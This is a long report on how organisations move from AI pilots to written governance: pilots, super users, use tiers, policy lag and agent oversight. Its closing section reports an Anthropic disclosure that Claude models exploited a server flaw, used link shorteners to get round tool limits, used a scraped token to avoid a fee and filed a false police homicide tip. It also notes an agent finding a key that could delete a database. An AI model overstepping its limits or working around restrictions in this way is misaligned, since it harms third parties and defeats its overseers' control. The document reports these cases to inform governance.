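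A pilot's participants are not typical staff with a typical amount of help. A department that gives everyone the tool but drops the pilot's office hours is doing something the pilot didn't test. When people choose to join, a pilot also tends to attract those who already like the technology. That makes it a poor guide to what will happen when the reluctant majority gets the tool, which is what bosses usually want to know.

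Short pilots also miss rare harms. Suppose an assistant puts a seriously false statement in one letter out of 2,000, and a pilot team sends 500 letters. The chance that the team sees no such error is (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 78%. If the organisation then sends 100,000 letters a year with the assistant, it should expect about 50 false statements. Finding no errors in 500 letters is compatible with an error rate as high as about 0.6% (roughly three divided by the number of letters, at the 95% confidence level), which would mean 600 bad letters a year. Even that upper limit is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody notices every error. The problem is worse for agents, since a single rare action can delete a database.

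A good result in one team may not transfer to another. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI helped weaker workers most and others in which it did harm. An AI assistant that drew on the conversations of successful support agents helped novices a great deal, because it passed on expertise they lacked. Consultants who used AI for a task beyond the model's ability were less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it. The consultants had an early model, and current ones would manage many more tasks. Even so, a customer service pilot is weak evidence of how well AI would work in the legal department.

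Use of the same tool can also vary widely between firms. Gradient Flow's *New Data Reveals Why Most Gen-AI Pilots Fail* summarises a trial of Microsoft's Copilot in which more than 90% of participants tried the tool. Employees used it in 6% of weeks at firms with low adoption and in 75% at firms with high adoption. The trial measured what people did over six months but didn't assess the quality of their work.

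### Where the bottom-up stage runs out

The most immediate weakness is that knowledge leaves with the person who has it. Pettersen and colleagues found two roll-outs that stayed unfinished because champions left or moved to other work. In one, a hospital transferred six of its eight trained super users off the ward during a four-week trial. Bergmann and Rapp (2026) interviewed super users and managers at a company whose new ERP system will affect more than 30,000 staff. *Sustaining Change Through People*, their paper, reports that new ways of working often depended on the commitment of particular individuals. The loss could be greater with AI, because a hospital still has a documented records system when a nurse leaves, but an AI enthusiast may leave only some prompts in a personal account.

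Pilots and super users sometimes leave behind a tool. BBVA's staff had made more than 20,000 custom GPTs by November 2025 and used about 4,000 of them frequently. Each GPT contains somebody's instructions and perhaps uploaded documents, which can go out of date. If a loan officer's GPT uses last year's lending limits, colleagues who rely on it will make the same mistake, and they may not know whom to tell. In Microsoft's survey, only 25% of the most advanced users and 14% of the rest reported documented, repeatable agent workflows at the organisation level.

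The other 16,000 or so GPTs may be abandoned experiments or one-off jobs, and some are probably duplicates. When people share tips mainly with friends, as the appointed super users on the cardiology unit did, other teams have to solve the same problem again. Some duplication is harmless, since two teams building the same tool shows a need for it. It becomes wasteful when somebody has to check each version.

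Enthusiasts also tend to judge their own ideas. In the studies that Pettersen and colleagues reviewed, early champions sometimes overestimated how ready their coworkers were, and some staff saw them as uncritical promoters. The person who built a tool has usually tested it on familiar cases and knows which odd answers to ignore. A colleague who tries it without preparation, on last month's most difficult files, is a better judge.

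However skilled super users are, they lack the authority to accept risk, which means deciding on the organisation's behalf that a possible harm is worth the benefit. Bergmann and Rapp found that they worked through relationships rather than formal power, which suits teaching but not this kind of decision. A social worker may be right that an assistant summarises youth-care files accurately, but isn't entitled to decide that a family's data may go into it, because the council answers to the family and the regulator if something goes wrong.

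### Johnson & Johnson and the case against early control

Johnson & Johnson, which makes medicines and medical devices, let experiments multiply and then cut them back. In Chandna's *Gen AI Present and Future*, its chief information officer, Jim Swanson, told an investor that for two years generative AI work had mostly consisted of pilots and proofs of concept. The company then set up a group to review nearly 900 uses and flag ethical, regulatory or compliance risks. It also required anyone who wanted the tools to take a course, and 47,000 employees took it.

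PYMNTS's *Johnson & Johnson* summarises an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report on the outcome. After about three years, the company had found that 15% of its uses delivered 80% of the value, and it was funding those and cutting the rest. If both figures refer to the 900, about 135 uses produced that 80%, and each was worth on average more than twenty times as much as one of the others. One of these high-value uses was an assistant that coaches sales representatives on how to talk to healthcare providers.

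One can read this as a warning about waste, since three years of work went largely into projects of little value. People who favour free experiment would argue instead that nobody could have picked the 135 in advance, and that a committee approving only obvious winners in the first year would have lost some of them. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which analyses ChatGPT Enterprise records from more than 1,500 organisations, gives them some support. It concludes that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work. A head office that is still learning isn't well placed to choose uses for everyone else.

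Abandoned projects are also an ambiguous sign. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) cites an S&P Global finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in one year, and treats it as part of a pattern of disappointment. Johnson & Johnson might well be among that 42%, but its cuts look more like the decision that is supposed to follow a pilot than a sign of disappointment.

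Engineers often make a related argument against pressure from above. In LeadDev's *Your AI champions are the key to engineering adoption* (2026), an IBM manager warns that forced use risks shallow adoption, and an engineer at the software firm Carta says people need to see a trusted peer use a tool. The gamed 200-query target suggests they have a point. But they object to orders to use AI, and limits on how people use it may not do the same damage. Carta's engineers also credit the chief executive and chief technology officer with giving them permission and time to experiment.

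The programmes that produced the most experiments are the strongest evidence that firms can combine control with discovery. BBVA's staff made thousands of custom GPTs in their first five months, while, according to OpenAI, the bank worked closely with its legal, compliance and IT security teams. Johnson & Johnson kept its language models inside secure systems and directed staff away from public tools. Both firms decided which tools people could use but gave them a good deal of freedom over what to try. Neither has a comparison showing how many ideas its reviews discouraged, but the number surely depends on how quickly reviewers respond. A super user who gets an answer within a day will probably keep asking, but one who waits three months for permission to test a spreadsheet assistant has good reason to go back to a personal account.

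## How does an organisation move from pilots to a written framework?

An organisation usually moves from pilots to a written framework in about seven steps: a short interim notice, an inventory of the AI that staff already use, one approved tool, a working group with power to decide, an intake form for new proposals, the written policy, and a date for reviewing it. It has the beginnings of a framework once someone with authority can tell a super user whether the assistant may read customers' files, and the next person who asks gets the same answer.

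Few organisations take all seven steps in that order. Nobody seems to have compared organisations that took them in different orders, so the argument for this order is based on what each step provides for later ones and on what happened when an organisation skipped one.

### From interim notice to review date

An interim notice is a page or less and goes out within days. It lists the information staff must not put into any AI tool, names whom they can ask, and states when fuller rules will follow. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, including the digital-platform lead of a national government body. About 94% of that body's development staff used generative AI every day while the policies were still unfinished. In the meantime, the team relied on a single rule, that real personal data must never reach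 the model, and masked such data before sending any text. A rule like this leaves most questions open, but it guards against disclosing personal data, which cannot be undone.

An organisation can skip the notice if the policy is only weeks away. A general duty on staff to protect personal data isn't a good reason to skip it, since Eindhoven's staff had one too.

The inventory records which tools each team uses, for which tasks and with which classes of data. Staff have good reasons to keep quiet, so the organisation has to promise, in writing and for a fixed period, that nobody will be disciplined for use they report. It should also say at the start that it can't keep every report confidential. If a nurse reports having pasted patients' records into a public chatbot, for example, the employer may have a legal duty to report a data breach, in the EU normally within 72 hours of learning about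 it.

The Australian Taxation Office wrote rules before it had a full picture of its own AI use. It adopted an automation and AI strategy in October 2022 and a policy on public generative AI tools in December 2023. The national audit office (ANAO) found that the tax office lacked a sufficient central view of its AI and that responsibilities were not always clear. In May 2024 the tax office was running 43 AI models that it had built itself, and by August 74% of its models in use lacked a completed ethics assessment under its own framework. It set up a governance committee in September 2024 and named an accountable official that November, two years after adopting the strategy. The missing assessments are not evidence that any model treated a taxpayer unfairly, but without them the tax office would have struggled to show that its models were fair. The ANAO now advises government bodies to keep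 a central inventory of their AI systems, which could cover each system's purpose, cost, risk and role in decisions.

The approved tool gives people somewhere to do the work that the notice told them not to do in a public chatbot. One tool is enough at first, because each additional one needs its own contract, privacy check and training. Niloy Ray of the American employment law firm Littler, quoted in the firm's *C-Suite Executives Are Advancing Workplace Generative AI Policies as Risks Mount*, says that organisations typically start by vetting particular tools and then look at specific tasks.

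A pilot can supply much of the written framework. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* reports that about 175 employees had Microsoft's Copilot in the North Carolina transport department's pilot, and that the department limited it to data and applications inside its approved Microsoft systems. Together with the compulsory course and human review of every output, those conditions amount to a draft policy for one tool, already tried by the pilot's participants. An employer that wants no AI at all can choose not to provide a tool, but its notice to staff is then a ban, and some will get round it by using AI on their phones.

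The working group decides the questions that the notice and the inventory have raised. It needs people from legal, IT, privacy and human resources, and somebody who does the work in question. It produces a series of decisions with reasons, which can later become rules in the policy. A charity with twelve staff can name one person instead. If a large organisation has no working group, staff will take their questions to whichever department they know, and the lawyers and the IT team may well give different answers.

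The American government told federal agencies to put people in charge of AI before their policies on generative AI were due. A 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* reports that the major agencies also had 90 days to convene a governance board and 180 to publish a strategy. The policy on generative AI was not due for 270 days, as CDO Magazine's *5 Vital Takeaways from OMB's AI Guidance for Federal Agencies* reports, and most agencies must update their inventory of AI uses every year. On that timetable, civil servants at a major agency would have a board to consult roughly six months before the policy was due, though agencies may have missed these deadlines.

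An organisation that writes its policy last can largely record what the group has already decided, while one that starts with the policy has to guess what people will ask. Organisations can delay writing the policy for a while, as the government digital team did, but not indefinitely, because unwritten rules are lost when the people who remember them leave.

Setting a review date takes the least effort of any step, since it needs only one sentence in the policy and an entry in somebody's calendar. It is also easy to leave out, because omitting it causes no immediate problems.

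### Sorting proposals into use tiers

An intake form collects proposals for new uses of AI and sorts them into use tiers, risk categories that determine how much review each proposal gets. Without tiers, a working group has to treat a request to tidy up meeting notes the same way as a request to let an agent pay insurance claims. Johnson & Johnson's review group had nearly 900 uses to consider. At eight proposals per fortnightly meeting, reviewing that many would take more than four years.

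The form can be short. It has to establish what the tool will do, which class of data it will handle, who will see the output before it takes effect, and whether the output will influence a decision about a particular person. For agents it also has to establish what the software can change and whether anyone can reverse the change. An insurer might sort the answers like this:

| Use tier | Example | Who decides |
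|---|---|---|
| Open | Drafting a job advert in the approved assistant | The employee |
| Light review | Summarising customers' policies for claims handlers | A trained reviewer, after a test on old cases |
| Full review | An agent that pays small claims | The working group, with legal and security advice |
| Barred | Inferring employees' emotions from video calls, which the EU AI Act generally bans | Nobody can approve it |

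The organisation also has to decide how to combine the answers on the form. If the form adds up points, an agent that maintains the insurer's servers could score low and get a light review even though it can delete the production database, because it reads no customer correspondence and influences no decision about a person. If a single worrying answer is enough to move a proposal up a tier, the same agent goes to full review. I expect this stricter method to send too many proposals up at first. The group can correct that by moving a type of use down a tier once it has approved several similar ones without trouble.

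The form also depends on honest answers. Someone keen to get a tool approved, knowing that "influences a decision" triggers full review, may write that the tool only "supports" one. Concrete questions, such as what the claims handler will do after reading the output, are harder to answer misleadingly. The group can also check a sample of open-tier uses to see whether people sorted them correctly.

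Tiers address a mismatch that Bosch and colleagues noticed in their interviews. Some organisations had given AI more authority than they could check, while others had built heavier safeguards than their modest uses needed. One retail bank requires a human in the loop for every AI system, although its AI mostly just makes suggestions. The interviewee acknowledged that this slows work down and said the bank deliberately accepts that to lower risk. The researchers offer the idea that trust depends on matching safeguards to authority as a hypothesis to test, but it is a sensible basis for an intake form. An organisation that gets three proposals a year can discuss them without a form.

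### MemberOrg

One of the fuller accounts of an organisation going through these steps comes from the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources. The organisation, a medium-sized not-for-profit membership body given the pseudonym MemberOrg, worked with the CIPD's research partner, the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), as part of a government-funded programme.

Since 2023, a consultation forum had given employees from every department at MemberOrg a direct voice in senior decisions. But when chat assistants spread that year, the legal team drafted AI guidelines and shared them with senior leaders without involving other employees. The case study calls this a "panic response". The guidelines worked as a compliance checklist, so employees had to assess the risks to accuracy, confidentiality and intellectual property on their own, without examples from typical MemberOrg tasks.

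An IFOW survey found that two-thirds of the workforce used general-purpose AI tools in their daily work, mainly to look things up. More advanced users had built their own agents to estimate fees and redirect emails. MemberOrg had not paid for any licences or officially adopted any tool. Other employees avoided AI altogether because they worried about compliance. A workshop and survey in 2024 had started a discussion that then stalled.

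For the project, MemberOrg formed a working group of five, mostly senior leaders, covering HR, legal, governance, IT and data. In September 2025 the group and IFOW held a half-day workshop, which half the workforce attended, from every team and level. Participants wanted AI to take over repetitive tasks, but they thought some uses were too trivial to justify the energy they use and others too risky. They warned that constantly checking AI's output is tiring, and that junior staff might lose the chance to learn from experienced colleagues. They also worried that if agents weren't documented, MemberOrg would lose vital knowledge when key people left.

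In an anonymous poll, only 47% of participants said they referred to the guidelines. Participants complained that the guidelines were abstract and subjective, and ignored environmental sustainability, one of the organisation's core values.

The case study treats the fact that only 47% of workshop participants had consulted the guidelines as confirmation that they weren't fit for purpose. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about a third of staff weren't using AI and had little reason to consult rules about it. If the participants resembled the whole workforce, and only AI users consulted the guidelines, then about 70% of users consulted them (47 out of 67). At least 30% of users didn't, which is still a problem, but a smaller one than the 47% figure suggests. The participants' specific complaints are better evidence that the guidelines weren't fit for purpose.

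MemberOrg then made several changes at once. It chose Copilot as its vetted tool, with paid licences and training for everyone, and began weekly surgeries where staff could bring problems. It planned to map how Copilot fitted into existing work. It also drew up a checklist for new uses, covering their effect on jobs, compliance with policy and ethical risks. It circulated updated guidelines for comment, and the working group became the permanent forum for decisions on AI. After issuing its notice in 2023, MemberOrg had effectively gone about two years without an approved tool, an owner or a review.

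The case study reports enthusiasm and momentum, but it does not measure how many people later consulted the new guidelines or stopped using personal accounts. One member of the working group had already noticed that tasks that would once have waited until the next quarter were now scheduled for the next week, and worried about coming to expect the same pace from colleagues.

This is also a single case, reported by its adviser, IFOW, which designed the survey, helped run the workshop and studied the result. MemberOrg is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the account. IFOW's *A People Challenge, Not a Tech One* (2026) presents it as one of eight cases that support a "people-centred" approach, which IFOW says it pioneered. The case illustrates well how guidelines can fail to reach the people they are for, but it is weak evidence that the remedy works.

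### Who owns the work

MemberOrg's lawyers drafted its first guidelines, but nobody there had the job of overseeing AI until the working group took it on. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) gives some idea of where other organisations put the job. It surveyed senior managers at 351 organisations in six world regions, and about 73% of the organisations already used AI.

Of the 282 respondents who gave a usable answer about reporting lines, 48 said their most senior AI governance role reported to the chief risk officer. The head of IT or technology was named by 32, an HR executive by 30, the board by 29, the chief executive by 27, the chief compliance officer by 21 and the chief data officer by 16. The largest group, 79, weren't sure. The researchers had chosen these senior people for their knowledge of how their organisations govern AI, so an ordinary employee would probably struggle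 to find out.

The results do not list the legal department separately, although lawyers often write the first rules. They know what the organisation could be liable for, and they write carefully. But if MemberOrg is typical, they may produce a list of risks for each employee to assess, which protects the organisation better than it guides the employee. An IT department can enforce a rule because it controls accounts and access, but it may not know whether a summary of a benefits file is good enough to act on. Risk and compliance teams already have methods for deciding which risks to accept, but they see fewer of the gains, and nobody blames them for an idea that staff never tried.

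A committee can combine all this knowledge. IFOW's eight case studies suggest that organisations did better when HR, legal, IT and operational leaders governed AI together, and that fragmented decisions led to shadow AI or rejection of new tools. But a committee makes it hard to say who is responsible. In the 351-organisation survey, 43 respondents said their highest AI governance role was a committee without a formal leader. A named executive is clearly responsible and can settle disputes between departments, but can't know every team's work. Only 22 respondents reported an AI governance role at executive level.

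An AI governance role's power to decide probably matters more than the department it sits in. Of 285 organisations that answered, 58 (20%) said their most senior AI governance role could approve or veto a system. In 113 (40%) the role was advisory but influential, in 56 it covered only documentation and compliance, and 39 described it as symbolic. These figures probably overstate the role's authority at ordinary employers, because the researchers found organisations partly by searching websites and job advertisements for terms such as "responsible AI lead".

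The American federal memo requires a chief AI officer and, at major agencies, a board. Having both seems best for a large organisation, because the board can hear from the people who know the work and the officer is accountable for the result. A smaller employer can get much the same effect by giving one senior person the final word and requiring them to consult others.

### Inventing rules and inheriting them

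Bosch and colleagues found that regulated firms take much of their AI governance from existing rules, while firms without an outside regulator have to create their own. At a defence surveillance company, export-control law requires the AI infrastructure to be physically located in the home country, which rules out many models. A company that develops driver-assistance systems works under car safety standards that determine what evidence it must produce.

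Firms that provide software services to other businesses mostly had to work out their own approach. One had an internal "centre of excellence" developing its methods. The researchers describe five levels of governance: absent, emerging, documented, enforced and adaptive (where policies change in response to experience). Most of the service firms were at the emerging level, with guidelines that nobody enforced, or the documented level, with explicit policies and approved tools. The researchers don't treat the highest level as a goal for every firm, since those with low-stakes uses may not need it.

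Organisations don't divide neatly into those that invent their rules and those that inherit them. The retail bank operates in a heavily regulated industry, but its interviewee described the rule about keeping a human in the loop as the bank's own commitment. The government digital body handles data on millions of citizens, yet its platform lead compared the lack of AI legislation to the "wild west", and the team made up its own rule. Inherited rules can also be out of date. The architect working on driver assistance said that methods for showing that AI is safe were several steps behind its use.

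Eighteen interviews, mostly about software development, can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest where each kind of organisation should begin. A bank or hospital can start its framework by listing the rules that already apply and telling staff what they mean for a chat assistant. A marketing agency has far fewer such rules, so it depends much more on its inventory of AI use to find out what needs deciding. A bank needs the inventory too, because its regulator won't know about tools that staff have built themselves, such as the loan officer's custom GPT.

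### How far employers have got

Formal policies have spread quickly among large American employers. Littler (2026) surveyed 303 executives, in-house lawyers and HR professionals in March 2026, and 68% said their organisation had a formal policy on AI at work. A year earlier, 38% had reported a specific policy and another 13% had only guidelines. The other measures in the survey are less common:

| Measure | Share of employers |
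|---|---|
| Formal AI policy | 68% |
| Formal review or approval process for tools or uses | 55% |
| Limits on what information staff may enter | 54% |
| Committee responsible for oversight | 45% |
| Checks on outside AI suppliers | 45% |
| Training on particular approved tools | 43% |
| Limits on AI for certain functions or decisions | 41% |
| Training on legal, compliance or ethical risks | 25% |
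| None of these measures | 13% |

At least a fifth of the employers with a formal policy don't restrict what staff may type into a tool, since 68% of employers have a policy and 54% limit data entry. Such a restriction might have prevented the leaks at Samsung and Eindhoven. By the same reasoning, at least 63% of employers with a policy provide no training on legal and ethical risks. Some of these policies may consist mostly of principles. The 55% figure for employers with a review process doesn't measure how long people wait for an answer.

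For *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), Giray, Demirörs and colleagues surveyed 204 software engineers in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Of the 132 who answered a question about how their employer supported the use of generative AI, 81% said it gave them access to tools, but only 41% said it had published policies or guidelines. That 41% is about 27% of all 204 respondents.

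Much of the gap between 68% and 27% comes from who answered and when. In Littler's sample, 62% of respondents were lawyers, who often write the policies. An engineer may never have seen a policy that a lawyer reports. Size matters too, because 55% of Littler's respondents worked for organisations with more than 5,000 employees. Of the largest employers, 79% had a policy. If that group means employers with more than 10,000 employees, about 60% of the rest had one. In Giray and colleagues' survey, 84% of engineers at organisations with more than 2,500 employees received some support for using AI, compared with 25% at organisations with ten or fewer.

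The engineers' survey also took place in 2025, when Littler's figure was 38%. Finally, Giray and colleagues asked about policies as a form of support. An engineer whose employer had published a ban might reasonably have answered that it gave no support, and so would not have been counted. The 27% is therefore probably too low, and the 68% is too high for employers in general. Neither figure measures how many employees know the rules.

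Company directors have fewer rules for their own AI use than they expect for their staff. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 104 directors of American public companies by Corporate Board Member and the Diligent Institute, the research arm of a company that sells software to boards. In the previous six months, 82% had used generative AI for board work, but 54% said their company had no guidance on directors' use of AI, and only 6% reported a formal policy specific to the board. With 104 respondents, the 54% could be off by about ten points either way, and the 6% is about six people.

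These figures don't contradict Littler's, since a company can have a detailed AI policy for staff without having applied it to the board. The omission matters because about 30% of the directors had used AI to summarise board papers or meeting materials, which are often among a company's most sensitive documents. Nearly half (49%) had heard of board members using consumer tools for board work, but 96% knew of no case of board materials going into an unapproved tool. Directors may use public chatbots only for background research, or, like other employees, they may not tell colleagues everything they paste.

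Directors may also lack an approved tool. In Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), advisers at the recruitment firm Korn Ferry say most directors have no access to their company's secure AI system. One describes a large company that had switched off the AI features in the software its directors use to read board papers. A board policy would do little at that company unless it also gave directors access to an approved tool.

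## Why do internal rules fall behind the technology?

An employer that has taken every step from interim notice to review date will probably still find, within a year, that parts of its policy describe tools staff have stopped using. Slow committees cause some of this, and an employer can speed them up. But even a fast committee can't write a good rule about an effect that hasn't appeared yet.

David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify the effort. Later they know about the harms, but by then other systems and habits depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

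Writers on law and technology describe a "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that oversee it. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert put the phrase in the title of a 2011 book on emerging technologies. People often confuse this problem with the difficulty of predicting how a technology will be used, but the two need different remedies. A council that could rewrite its policy overnight would still have to guess what staff will do with a tool they got last week, and a council that knew everything about the tool would still fall behind if it needed a year to approve a policy.

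The Collingridge dilemma is milder for one employer than for a whole society. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, traces the dilemma to the fact that a technology normally develops before its harms become clear. An employer can partly avoid this problem by learning from other organisations' accidents. Any council that read about Samsung in 2023 knew, two years before Eindhoven's leak, that staff paste confidential material into chatbots. An employer can also withdraw a tool in a day, which few governments can do, but it is harder to change the habits staff have formed. BBVA's staff frequently use about 4,000 custom GPTs, and if the bank decided to abandon staff-built tools, it would have to find out what each one does and replace it.

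### Four lags

Rules can be late for four reasons, and an employer that speeds up the wrong part of the process gains little.

The knowledge lag is the time between an event and when someone with power over the rules learns of it. At the insurer whose "summarise" button adds nonexistent flood cover, it could last for months if claims handlers correct their letters without reporting the error. The lag is likely to be longest where staff hide their AI use.

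The drafting lag runs from that moment until the policy covers the problem. It includes consultation, legal review and the wait for the next board meeting. MemberOrg's lawyers wrote guidelines in 2023, and staff got an updated draft only after the September 2025 workshop.

The control lag is the time until software enforces the rule. Eindhoven had a principle of careful handling, but its staff could still upload youth-care files to public AI websites. Controls can also come before the written rule. A security team can block a website in an afternoon, and staff then see an error message with no explanation of what to do instead.

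The legal lag is the delay in outside law, which a single employer can do little to shorten. Often a law exists, but it is unclear how its words apply. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) studied how the companies that develop the most advanced AI use it internally, where it says governance "appears absent". It examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be read broadly enough to include a company's use of its own system, although many people would take it to mean a public release. Dutch officials are similarly unsure how open government law applies to their ChatGPT conversations.

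Within the organisation, the delays add up. If the insurer takes 12 weeks to learn about the flood cover error, 10 to redraft its guidance and 6 to change the software, the correction takes 28 weeks. Halving the drafting time would save 5 weeks. A monitored mailbox for reporting AI errors might cut the first stage to 2 weeks, saving 10. Employers probably concentrate on the drafting anyway, because a committee can see that a document is late but not that an error has gone unreported.

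### How a rule goes stale

A rule can also become outdated without anyone at the organisation changing anything, most easily when it names a product. "Staff may use the assistant for drafting" might be sensible when the assistant is a chat window. If the supplier then gives it the ability to send emails and edit shared files, nobody has decided whether the permission covers the new abilities. Because the organisation hasn't bought anything new, nothing prompts a review.

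Suppliers also replace the model behind a product, sometimes within months. An insurer that tested its "summarise" button on fifty old letters in October could have a different model behind the same button by December. The new model may well be better on average, but it can make mistakes on different letters, and the October results are little help in predicting which ones. If the insurer has kept the fifty letters and the correct answers, it can repeat the test in an afternoon.

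Better models also make some rules too strict. An employer that banned AI from all analysis after reading about the consultants who did worse with it on one task would be forbidding work that current models do well. Staff who notice may conclude that the rest of the policy is out of date too, including rules that still apply, such as those on personal data.

Even an unchanged model can become less accurate over time. Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026), in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, describe "data drift", in which the material a system receives gradually stops resembling the material its builders used. If the insurer rewrites its policy documents in a new format, a tool that summarised the old ones accurately may start missing exclusions.

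Rules stay current for longer when they refer to what a tool can do and which data classes it may handle. The organisation can keep product names in a separate list. The list will still go out of date, but one named person can update it without board approval.

### The approval queue

Delays also grow when requests arrive faster than an organisation can review them. If staff submit 15 requests a week to use AI in new ways, and a committee clears 10 at each fortnightly meeting, the backlog grows by 20 a fortnight. After six months, or 13 meetings, it reaches 260. If the committee takes requests in order, someone who applies then will wait 26 meetings, or a year.

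Meeting every week would help less than one might hope:

| Arrangement | Requests reaching the committee per fortnight | Committee's capacity per fortnight | Backlog after six months | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee reviews everything | 30 | 10 | 260 | 52 weeks |
| Committee meets twice as often | 30 | 20 | 130 | 13 weeks |
| Standing rule settles 80% of requests | 6 | 10 | None | Until the next meeting |

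A standing rule gives the same answer to every request of a certain kind, such as those in the lower use tiers on an intake form. In this example, it prevents a backlog if it settles at least two-thirds of requests, leaving the committee with the 10 it can handle. In practice it should settle more, because requests don't arrive evenly and a committee with no spare capacity can't catch up after a busy month.

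If the organisation introduces the standing rule late, it still has to clear the requests that have already built up. With 6 new requests a fortnight and capacity for 10, the committee can take on 4 old ones, so a backlog of 260 would take 65 fortnights, or two and a half years, to clear. Applying the rule to the backlog as well settles 208 of the 260 at once, and the committee can clear the remaining 52 in six months.

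Few real queues would reach 260, since people stop applying when they see that nobody gets an answer. Some drop the idea and others go ahead without permission, and both shorten the queue. A fall in requests may therefore mean that shadow AI is rising. The committee would learn more from the waiting time, or from asking teams what they do now that they have stopped applying.

The standing rule has a weakness too, because nobody checks what it lets through. It settles 24 requests a fortnight, or 624 a year. If people misclassify one in fifty, about a dozen uses a year will miss a review they needed. That is a reason to check a sample, but a dozen mistakes among mostly harmless uses is still much better than a year's wait for everyone.

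### When the output is an action

An instruction to check the output before using it works only if there is time to check, and an agent may not leave any. If the insurer lets an agent pay small claims, the payment is the output, and the money has gone before anyone can check it.

An organisation can restore the pause by making the agent ask permission before every action. But if an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each one, the reviews would take 33 minutes of every hour. Somebody who has clicked "approve" 190 times is also unlikely to read the next request carefully. Lanzolla and colleagues found a similar strain at the stock exchange company Nasdaq, where market-surveillance systems can produce hundreds of high-risk alerts a second and surges can overwhelm the people who investigate them.

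A more practical rule is to require permission only for irreversible actions, such as deleting records, paying money or writing to someone outside the organisation. Somebody then has to know which actions those are and which of them the agent can take. At PocketOS the agent's task was routine, but the key it found in the code could delete the production database.

An agent's mistakes can also spread to connected systems, which Lanzolla and colleagues call "propagation risk". If an agent enters the wrong address in a customer's file, the billing system could send invoices to a stranger and the fraud system could flag the customer for an unexplained move. A policy that puts each team in charge of its own tools makes nobody responsible for errors that spread from one team's system to another's.

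Large companies are already working with agents. For the third quarter of 2026, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG reported that 62% of the American organisations it surveyed were building, testing or deploying them, up from 53% a quarter earlier. One passage on the same page calls the 62% "deployment", which overstates it, because a company testing an agent may never put it to work. KPMG sells advice on adopting AI and interviews executives. Its second-quarter release, *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), describes a sample of 204 leaders at firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. If the third-quarter sample was about the same size, each percentage could be off by about seven points either way, so part of the nine-point rise may be chance. The figures don't describe organisations such as charities or town councils.

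The growth in systems that combine several agents is harder to interpret. KPMG's third-quarter page gives a figure of 25%, up from 6% in the previous two quarters, but its June release reported that 18% of organisations were orchestrating multiple agents, up from 9%. KPMG presumably asked different questions.

In the same third-quarter survey, 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not decide on its own. Even if all of them work with agents, at least 13% of the sample have agents in some stage of development and no such rule, which is about a fifth of those working with agents. By contrast, 74% require a cost review when they approve a project. Finance departments already know how to review costs, but apparently fewer companies have settled who should write down which decisions an agent may not make.

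### The false police tip

Companies that build AI are usually the first to run new agents, so their accidents give other employers some warning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed several actions that Claude models had taken on real websites and servers. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool.

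Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive. But by Anthropic's account, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

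Those instructions were a fairly careful written rule for an agent, and they covered purchases and passwords. But a false witness statement isn't obviously "destructive" in the sense an engineer would mean, and the instructions included no general requirement to consider who would read the form.

The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip until then. They found it afterwards in the website's records, where it had been labelled as spam and not forwarded to investigators. The harm was small because of that label, not because of anything Anthropic did. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)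 reports that the authorities criticised the two-month delay.

According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing records of its models' work. It began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened the review to other tests in which Claude could reach the internet. An ordinary employer that keeps no record of what its agents do would have nothing to review, and its knowledge lag would last until someone outside complained.

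Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. An employee who did this would probably know they were avoiding a charge. Employers assume that kind of knowledge, without stating it, when they write rules for staff, so those rules may not work for an agent.

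The company's response was mainly technical. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some tests offline, began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems and changed its training. It built software that blocked every one of the reported cases in testing, but the company already knew those cases, and the next unwanted action may look different. Anthropic acknowledges that training models to behave well isn't enough, at least in the short term.

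Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and says that, to its knowledge, no customer data was involved. But it is judging its own products, and as Rijo points out, the report doesn't include the number of incidents or the share of runs affected. Readers therefore can't tell whether an agent is likely to do this sort of thing once in a hundred tasks or once in a million. Whatever the rate, restricting what an agent can reach works as soon as an employer does it, whereas a better instruction has to anticipate the next form the behaviour takes.

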